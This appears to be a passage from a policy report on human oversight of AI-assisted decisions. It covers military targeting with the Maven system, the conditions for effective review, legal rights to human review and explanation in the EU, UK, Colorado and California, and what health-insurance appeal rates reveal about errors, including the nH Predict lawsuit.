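Reviewers face the hardest conditions in war. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system also helped choose the weapons in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Commanders still made the decisions, but according to Kahn and colleagues, information that used to take hours or days reached them in minutes.

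Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. Independently checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 1,000 hours of staff time. Maven is attractive partly because it saves such time. Before the Iran war, a 20-person US unit used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

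On the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The cause is disputed. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reports that the military thought it was hitting a nearby naval base and that outdated intelligence was probably the cause. It adds that people have focused blame on AI even where there is no evidence that anyone used it.

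In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

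Both explanations may be true. If a database still listed the building as part of a military base, software that relied on it would treat the building as a target, and so would an officer who checked the software's output against the same database. Only new information, such as a recent photograph, could reveal the mistake, and obtaining and examining it takes time. On this account, the fault would lie in a process that left no time for such a check, even if the software processed its data correctly.

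There is also no good evidence that Maven made earlier strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced AI there. AI may not have caused the increase, since the fighting may have changed in other ways. But under Green's approach, the military would have to show that its officers could catch wrong targets before relying on them to do so. This is more important for strikes than for benefits decisions, because a strike cannot be reversed on appeal.

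### The case for keeping a person involved

A reviewer who misses most errors can still be useful. The clerks in the example caught only 40 per cent of wrongful refusals, but that spared 80 people from going without money. Reviewers are also most useful in cases unlike any in the system's training data, and average results can hide this. For example, a claimant may have a court order or a recent bereavement that the form has no field for. A person can recognise that the usual rule doesn't fit, whereas the system may process the claim as normal.

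Some field evidence suggests that human reviewers do catch some of the AI's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found staff were less likely to follow the score when the software displayed the wrong one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another study there, staff judgement reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation to 9 per cent, from 20 per cent for the algorithm alone.

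Defenders of human review also point to accountability. A claimant or judge can ask a clerk why she refused a claim, and expect her to give reasons and answer for them. People may also take more care over a decision when their name is on it.

Green replies that the wrong person often ends up accountable. A clerk with two minutes per file did not choose the system or the time limit, so it is unfair to blame her for the errors she misses. This is a strong objection to making the clerk solely responsible, but it doesn't justify removing her. The manager who bought the system and set the time limit can answer for the error rate, while the clerk answers for how she handled an individual case.

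The argument about unusual cases supports letting clerks take a case out of the automated process, but it does not show that they should check all 2,000 refusals. It also does not justify an office advertising a system as safe because a human is "in the loop". *Humanwashing* recommends asking what effect that person has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

### What effective review needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which tiredness can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly. In practice, each condition depends on the organisation's choices.

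Time is the most obvious constraint on reviewers. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 2,000 refusals need about 667 hours of work. An office that budgets 67 hours gives its clerks about two minutes for each refusal, so they can only skim. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was bad at marking. An office that cannot spare 667 hours would probably do better to review a third of its refusals properly than to skim them all.

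The reviewer also needs information that the AI lacked or may have misread. A clerk needs the original payslip and, when something is unclear, permission to phone the claimant or the employer. The AI can help by showing her exactly where it found each fact, as the assistant for default judgments did.

A clerk has authority when her decision takes effect without a struggle. An override should not count against her in a performance review or require more paperwork than an acceptance. The Home Office tool doesn't meet this standard because it requires an explanation only for rejections. An office that wants reasons for overrides can also ask for a short reason for acceptances, such as which document the clerk looked at. The staff in Allegheny County show that people will sometimes override a system despite such obstacles, but offices should still avoid creating them.

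Clerks can also record their own decision before they see the AI's. This has improved results in some experiments, because people have to think about the case first. It also gives the office a record of when the AI changed someone's mind, and whether the change was for the better. But people may cling to their first answer. The cadets and the public both gave an answer before receiving any advice, and both were reluctant to change it even when the advice was right. Deciding every case from scratch also removes most of the time saved by using AI, so an office might do this only for a random sample.

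None of these measures guarantees that reviewers will catch errors, so the office has to test whether they do. It can plant files with known answers among the real ones. Some would contain a wrongful refusal, caused for example by a misread payslip, and others a correct refusal. Clerks should know that such tests take place but not which files are tests, and nobody's benefit should depend on the result. The planted errors need to be about as subtle and as rare as real ones, because clerks who see an obvious mistake in every fifth file will be unusually alert.

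Suppose the office plants 100 wrongful refusals and 200 correct ones over several months. The clerks catch 40 of the wrongful refusals and wrongly reverse 10 of the correct ones, which gives the rates of 40 and 5 per cent in the earlier example. The true rate of wrong reversals could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 9 per cent. If clerks catch 40 per cent of wrongful refusals, the total number of errors after review could be anywhere from 163 to 282, compared with 200 without review. The office would have to plant more correct refusals to tell whether its reviewers were reducing the total.

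## What rights to human review and appeal does the law give?

Several laws give people the right to have a decision reconsidered when software was involved in making it. This right matters because a clerk who reviews benefit refusals, for example, usually sees only what is in the file, and the claimant may know that the file is wrong. The laws differ on how involved the software must be. Under some of them, an organisation may be able to avoid its duties by having a person look briefly at the AI's output.

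### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Automated processing includes simple formulas, so Article 22 would cover a rule like Robodebt's, although the AI Act probably would not.

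GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* sets out three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not guarantee these rights when a law authorises the automation. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, which may include human intervention. A benefits office usually gets its powers from legislation,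 so a claimant's right to a human reviewer may depend on the wording of her country's law.

The article also sets no standard for the quality of the review. The reviewer can be the clerk's closest colleague, and the refusal can stay in force during the review. The office normally has a month to respond to a request, which is a long time for someone who needs the money for rent.

The biggest difficulty with Article 22 is the word "solely". Read literally, it would let an office avoid the article by having a clerk click "approve". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the UK regulator's guidance on an earlier British version of the article, describes a solely automated process as one that excludes any human influence on the outcome. It adds that a process falls outside the rule if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it. Under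 similar joint guidelines from EU regulators, a token check does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

That covers a clerk who approves results without considering them, but not one who spends two minutes on each file, weighs the result in good faith and misses most of the errors. Her involvement may be enough to take the decision outside Article 22, in which case the claimant loses the right to ask for a better review.

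### SCHUFA: when a credit score is the decision

A person known in court papers as OQ failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

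The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, in which a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

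The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender might know only the score. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but would not have had to explain it.

The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that in the same ruling the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. An organisation therefore breaks the law if it automates a decision without a valid exception, even if nobody objects. This helps people who never learn that a score was involved.

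The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, because the test is how much the score matters in practice. Staff in Poland's job centres had the final say but overrode the profiling system in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. A court that followed SCHUFA would probably treat a profile like that as the decision.

However, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out, the test depends on how the lender uses the score. If one bank refuses everyone with a low score and another treats the score as a minor factor, the agency's score counts as a decision only at the first bank. The agency may not know how each bank uses it. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether the score had been decisive for OQ and whether an exception applied.

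### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The GDPR also gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit inadequate.

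The agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The compliance site Legiscope summarises the standard as an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. The CJEU suggested that one way to do this is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

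This could be very useful to a claimant. Suppose the benefits system has misread her weekly wages of 190 as 1,900. A letter that reads "we recorded weekly wages of 1,900, and would have approved your claim if they had been below 400" would show her what to correct, whereas a list of the system's 40 inputs and their weights would probably not help her.

Companies often refuse to explain a score, arguing that the method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court, not the company, then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

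### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, which does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. It covers most of the high-risk systems on the act's list. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

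A claimant could therefore get an explanation under Article 86 even if a clerk had studied her file carefully. But she could not use Article 86 to demand a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already give her a right to an explanation.

The right formally began on 2 August 2026, but, like the act's monitoring duty, it will have little effect until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. The exemption for older systems may also keep the right from applying to many existing hiring and credit tools.

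The European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR in November 2025. The change would let a company use Article 22's contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. At present, a bank with plenty of loan officers may struggle to show that full automation is "necessary" for a loan. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, which reproduces the official text, lists the original Article 22 as still in force.

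### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was produced by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work.

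This wording makes it much harder to argue that one click is enough human involvement. Much still depends on what "meaningful" means, and ministers can make regulations that say whether certain kinds of involvement qualify. They could require a proper look at the evidence or accept a quick check.

The UK made the test clearer but removed most of the prohibition. An organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or specific legislation before it fully automates a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data. An office that handles disability benefits would still face tight restrictions because it uses health records, while an employer that ranks ordinary job applications generally would not.

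The employer must still give applicants information about automated decisions, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Applicants therefore have rights after the decision similar to those under the GDPR, but the employer can automate the decision more easily.

### What triggers Colorado's new act

The US federal memo M-25-21 directs agencies to offer appeals when appropriate but creates no rights for the public. Some states have gone further. Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

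The act applies when an automated output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The act can still apply when a person makes the final decision. It also covers software that follows simple rules, with exceptions such as calculators and some spreadsheets.

The state's attorney general must write the detailed rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the first, a factor is trivial only if its effect is trifling or incidental, regardless of whether other factors matter more. Under the second, a factor can be trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. If an employer bases 80 per cent of its decision on an interview and 20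 per cent on an AI score, the score would almost certainly not be trivial under the first definition, but it might be under the second.

Under both versions, the department presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker saw it before deciding, and the decision was consistent with it. The organisation can then produce evidence to the contrary.

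The department chose the second definition in an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, but criticized the presumption for treating agreement as proof of influence. The criticism has some merit. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a perfect recruiter who ignored its advice would still agree with it 95 times, and the presumption would cover all 95 decisions.

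But the employer can rebut the presumption, and it has the records. A rejected applicant cannot know whether the recruiter read her CV, so she would almost always fail if she had to prove that the score influenced the decision.

Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. Robodebt and MiDAS are strong evidence against that exclusion, since both applied fixed rules.

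The act already excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips calls this exclusion helpful to employers. The exclusion is reasonable for software that sorts documents by date, but riskier for a language model that condenses a 60-page file into one page. If the model leaves out the claimant's court order, the clerk may refuse her without knowing the order exists.

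### Notice, explanation and correction in Colorado

An organisation must tell people before it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the result is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell them how to find out which system it used and where the data came from, and how to exercise their other rights.

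The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require these explanations to be specific. A company could not just cite its "internal standards". If a landlord charged a double deposit because software rated a tenant 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, the landlord would have to disclose that score and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how its system had influenced a decision would break the rules.

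Business groups object to some of this. Crenshaw argues that people could use disclosed scores to figure out how a fraud or credit model works, and would prefer companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. The tenant might then learn that the landlord used "rental history" but not that the software had rated her a high risk.

People can also correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. A tenant could correct a record of unpaid rent but could not insist on a particular score. Under the August draft, the company would then have to repeat the decision with the correct data. If the company had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, it would have to accept the tenant's word that the data was wrong. That would help people whose records contain errors they cannot easily disprove, such as another person's debt.

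### Human review in Colorado

A person who gets an adverse result can ask for meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Without further rules, a company could refuse by claiming that reviews cost too much.

The August draft narrows that loophole by requiring the company to prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. Relevant factors include the harm, whether it can be reversed, the cost of a review and the company's size. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, the department would presume that a review was reasonable.

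The draft gives the example of a tenant whose landlord will not renew her lease. The software counted several violations of her rental agreement but had no record that investigations had cleared her of some. Running it again would produce the same answer, so a person must look at her evidence.

In another, less reassuring example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card because her credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and does not have to examine the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Colorado act itself, which defines meaningful human review as including consideration of the relevant, available primary evidence. If her score wrongly includes a stranger's debt, the review would miss the error, and she would have to find and correct it herself.

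Under the August draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Management must not steer the reviewer, and automated decision-making technology may not assist the review. This ban on assistance keeps a system from being used to confirm its own mistake, but it could also rule out tools like the one that helped law students find more defects in debt cases.

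Crenshaw argues that the interim draft still goes beyond the act, and describes the act as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits the act's requirements that the reviewer also consider primary evidence, have enough information to understand the system's output, and not default to it.

Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a review may come too late. An employer that rejects an applicant on 1 March 2027 can wait until 31 March to explain why. If she asks for a review that day, the August draft gives the employer another 45 days, until 15 May, and by then it may have filled the job. The draft would require organisations to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". A suspension could keep a tenant in her home, but few employers would hold a job open for ten weeks.

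### What Colorado dropped, and how it enforces the rest

The new act replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The 2024 law applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. The 2026 test requires the AI's output to have affected the outcome, which an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq describes as a higher bar.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature also dropped the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The 2024 law would have required organisations to look for problems before they harmed anyone, whereas the new act relies more on people noticing them afterwards. That works better for an individual error, such as a misread payslip, than for a system that rejects too many students, because no single student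 can see the pattern.

The act covers health care and insurance, but most of its duties do not apply to health-care organisations subject to the federal medical privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the act. The act also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. If a court read that exclusion broadly, a system like MiDAS might fall outside the act.

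Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a problem can be fixed, the organisation normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The rule granting this grace period expires in 2030. Each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, with a civil penalty of up to $20,000 under the state's consumer protection law.

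An applicant whose employer ignores her request for a review cannot sue under Colorado's new act, although she can still sue under existing laws against discrimination. In the EU, she could complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation. Colorado's approach protects companies from large numbers of lawsuits over paperwork, but it leaves enforcement of her right to a review dependent on the attorney general's priorities. For the act's first financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

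The rules were still open to change after a public hearing on 26 October. Business groups wanted more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw, who objects that the promise is not binding.

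The AI company xAI filed a lawsuit challenging the 2024 law in April 2026, before the legislature replaced it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that the case could delay the new act too. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of the lawsuit. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Organisations therefore should not count on a delay.

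### California: opt out or appeal

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. They are part of the state's privacy law and apply only to businesses that are above a certain size or that trade heavily in personal data. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not public benefits.

The rules apply when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the system's output without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

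A business covered by the rules can choose to protect people by letting them opt out of the automated process or by letting them appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn the decision. Opting out protects people before any harm occurs, and they do not have to find a mistake first. Appeals are cheaper for the business, because many people who get a bad result will not challenge it. Appeals can also work better for the person if the automated process is usually more accurate than the alternative, because only those who get a bad result need a human to look at their case.

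The business does not have to offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess how well they would do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant may find it hard to prove that the system does not work.

| | When the rights apply | What a person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The decision is based solely on automated processing, which can include a score that others draw strongly on | An explanation and, in most private-sector cases, human intervention |
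| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision is based on output from a listed high-risk system | An explanation |
| UK | There is no meaningful human involvement | Information and human intervention |
| Colorado | The output materially influences the decision | An explanation, correction of facts and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
| California | The output replaces human decision-making | Notice, access to information, and either an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

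### One recruiter under four laws

Suppose a large employer recruits in all four places. Its software ranks 87 applicants for a job. The recruiter looks at the list for a minute, opens no CVs and invites the top ten to interview. The applicant ranked 11th gets a rejection.

In the EU, the employer can argue that a person made the decision, so it was not "solely" automated. The applicant has the better argument, because the glance was a token check and the recruiter followed the ranking completely. The SCHUFA ruling also supports her, although it concerned a score from an outside agency. But she might have to go to a regulator or a court to establish that the decision was solely automated.

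The argument is simpler in the UK, where a recruiter's glance at the list does not count as meaningful human involvement. California's rules also apply, because the recruiter analysed only the list, but the exception for hiring may leave the applicant without an appeal. In Colorado, the employer owes her an explanation and probably a review, because the ranking clearly influenced the outcome.

Now suppose the recruiter reads the applicant's CV for 30 seconds with the ranking in view and agrees with the software. The recruiter has been trained to use the ranking and is free to override it. The employer can plausibly argue in the EU, the UK and California that a person made the decision. If that argument succeeds, the applicant cannot demand a human review under any of those laws. In Colorado the presumption still applies, because the recruiter saw the ranking and the result matched it. The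 employer would have to show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information, which is difficult after a 30-second reading.

| What the recruiter does | EU | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the list and opens no CVs | Probably covered | Covered | Covered, but the hiring exception may apply | Covered |
| Reads the CV for 30 seconds with the ranking in view | Disputable | Disputable | Disputable | Covered unless the employer proves independent review |
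| Studies the CV and records a view before seeing the ranking | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Colorado chose the second definition, so its law is closer to California's than it appears in the table. An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter understood the subject, analysed other substantial information and had authority to decide. This is much like California's test of human involvement. The main remaining difference is that Colorado presumes the software mattered. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, had urged Colorado to tighten its threshold and compared it with California's.

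The answer can also differ between applicants for the same job. Suppose the recruiter carefully reads the top 20 CVs and ignores the other 67. The employer can truthfully say its process involves human judgement, but nobody assessed the applicant ranked 60th. The ranking alone decided her application, so she should have the same rights as if no recruiter had been involved.

The applicant would first need to find out that nobody had opened her CV. The GDPR gives her a right to learn about the system's logic only if the decision was automated, and she doesn't know whether it was. Colorado's August draft avoids this problem by requiring the employer to describe the roles of both the software and any human reviewers. Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help her in a similar way once the high-risk rules take effect, because it entitles her to ask what part the AI played even if a person made the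 final decision.

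## Do appeals correct wrong decisions?

A right to appeal helps only if people use it and the reviewer corrects the mistake. This can be checked in US health insurance, because federal rules require many insurers to publish how often they deny care and how often they reverse denials on appeal. The figures combine decisions by people and by software, so they show how well appeals work in general but not how accurate the AI is.

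### How many people appeal, and how many win

Nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, needs prior authorisation for some kinds of care. The health research organisation KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly, reversing about 380,000 denials. More than 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed them.

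KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed an average of 67 per cent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. This is a simple average of the insurers' percentages, because most did not publish the number of appeals. The earlier figure of 80.7 per cent was not limited in the same way, so the drop does not show that appeals became harder to win.

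Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, have much lower appeal rates. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers on the federal marketplace denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or 0.3 per cent. These were bills for care patients had already received, and a quarter of the reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, which many patients would have had no reason to appeal.

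| | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes), prior authorisation, 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| Marketplace, prior authorisation, 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
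| Marketplace, bills after care, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |

### Why people do not appeal

In 2025 the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, surveyed 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance. One in five said an insurer had denied them or a family member care that a doctor recommended. The foundation's report, *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, found that about half of those who experienced a denial appealed. That share is far higher than the rate in insurers' figures, perhaps because people remember the denials that mattered to them and may count a phone call as an appeal.

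Some people who did not appeal doubted that they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. Many others thought an appeal would make no difference, and they may have been too pessimistic. Of the people who challenged a denial of prior authorisation, 30 per cent got the recommended care, a quarter got approval for a different kind of care, and a third were refused again.

Even a successful appeal can come too late to prevent harm. Nearly 80 per cent of people who had received an answer about prior authorisation had waited two weeks or more. Among everyone who had been denied prior authorisation, 41 per cent said the denial delayed care and 28 per cent said it made a health problem worse.

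### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 200 people. Twenty of them appeal and 16 win, which leaves 184 decisions wrong. The office can truthfully report that 80 per cent of these appeals succeeded, but it has corrected only 8 per cent of its wrongful refusals.

The reversal rate also depends on who else appeals. If only those 20 people appeal, the rate is 80 per cent (16 of 20). If 60 people whom the office correctly refused also appeal and all lose, it falls to 20 per cent (16 of 80). In both cases, 10 per cent of the system's refusals are wrong (200 of 2,000).

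The Medicare Advantage figures leave the error rate just as uncertain. Even if every appeal in 2024 reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98 per cent, if every one was wrong. The true share is probably well below 80.7 per cent, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but some of them are too ill or discouraged to try. To narrow the range, someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of unappealed denials.

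A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. A low reversal rate can result from reviewers deferring to their colleagues. In 2025 Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16 per cent of appealed marketplace denials, while Centene reversed 54 per cent. The public cannot tell from these rates whether Health Care Service Corporation makes better initial decisions or reviews them less carefully on appeal.

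### The lawsuit over nH Predict

People discussing nH Predict often quote a reversal rate as an error rate. The software, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

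Lokken's estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the software in place of medical professionals while knowing it had a 90 per cent error rate. It also alleges that UnitedHealth counted on only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealing.

No court has decided whether these figures are correct. According to Potter, the 90 per cent is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would be very little evidence about the other 9,980. The alleged appeal rate is far below the 11.5 per cent that KFF found across Medicare Advantage, though KFF's figure covers every insurer and many kinds of care.

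UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and that the lawsuit has no merit. But the software's estimates could still influence those decisions. Potter cites reporting that naviHealth told staff to keep patients' stays in 2023 within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that those who missed the target risked discipline. If so, staff who disagreed with the software had a strong reason to follow it anyway.

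The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the patients sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents about how the software works, its purpose, its oversight and the incentives of the staff who used it. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the software's data, rules or source code, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The patients could therefore win by proving that software replaced doctors, even if no one established how often the software was wrong.

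The case is still far from a verdict. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add the filed rate doctrine, a defence that generally stops courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator. The court agreed on 1 September in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), which also gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts. In an earlier timetable, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the patients until 31 December to ask to represent everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may move later, because the court has asked both sides to propose extensions.

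### Rules on AI in coverage decisions

As of March 2026, Congress had passed no law specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to KFF, and the Trump administration held that state AI laws should not apply. But general insurance rules cover decisions that involve AI. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. If a patient still meets those criteria, a plan should not be able to end her care just because software predicted a shorter stay.

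Since January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons when they deny prior authorisation, California Insider reports. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI. Medicare's own test of AI in prior authorisation began in six states in January 2026, but little information about the technology is public.

According to KFF, some states have passed laws that aim to keep a person involved when an insurer denies a claim, let regulators audit the data used to train AI, or make technology companies test their systems and disclose the results. Requiring a person's involvement may achieve little by itself. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. At that rate, the doctor involved in each denial could not have read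 the patient's file.

State laws also miss many people, because a federal law, ERISA, largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. These plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, proposes that states instead regulate coverage algorithms as products. Vendors would have to validate an algorithm before selling it, monitor it afterwards and disclose enough for patients to appeal. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, calls this extremely clever but notes Oliva's warning that courts might still apply ERISA to such a law.

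### What a person needs besides an explanation

A claimant who receives a letter saying "your income is too high" knows why the office refused her. She cannot challenge the refusal until she learns that it recorded her weekly wages as 1,900. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, calls this "explanation without evidence". It is one of five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- the person gets no explanation;
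- she gets an explanation but no evidence with which to check it;
- she has evidence but nowhere to take it;
- the reviewer has no clear standard for deciding the appeal;
- she wins, but nobody corrects the decision.

Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first of these. Explanations also often have a different purpose from appeals. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes "recourse", which helps a person qualify next time, from "contestability", which helps her show that the decision was wrong. Telling a rejected borrower to pay off a credit card is recourse, and it assumes that the bank was right to reject her.

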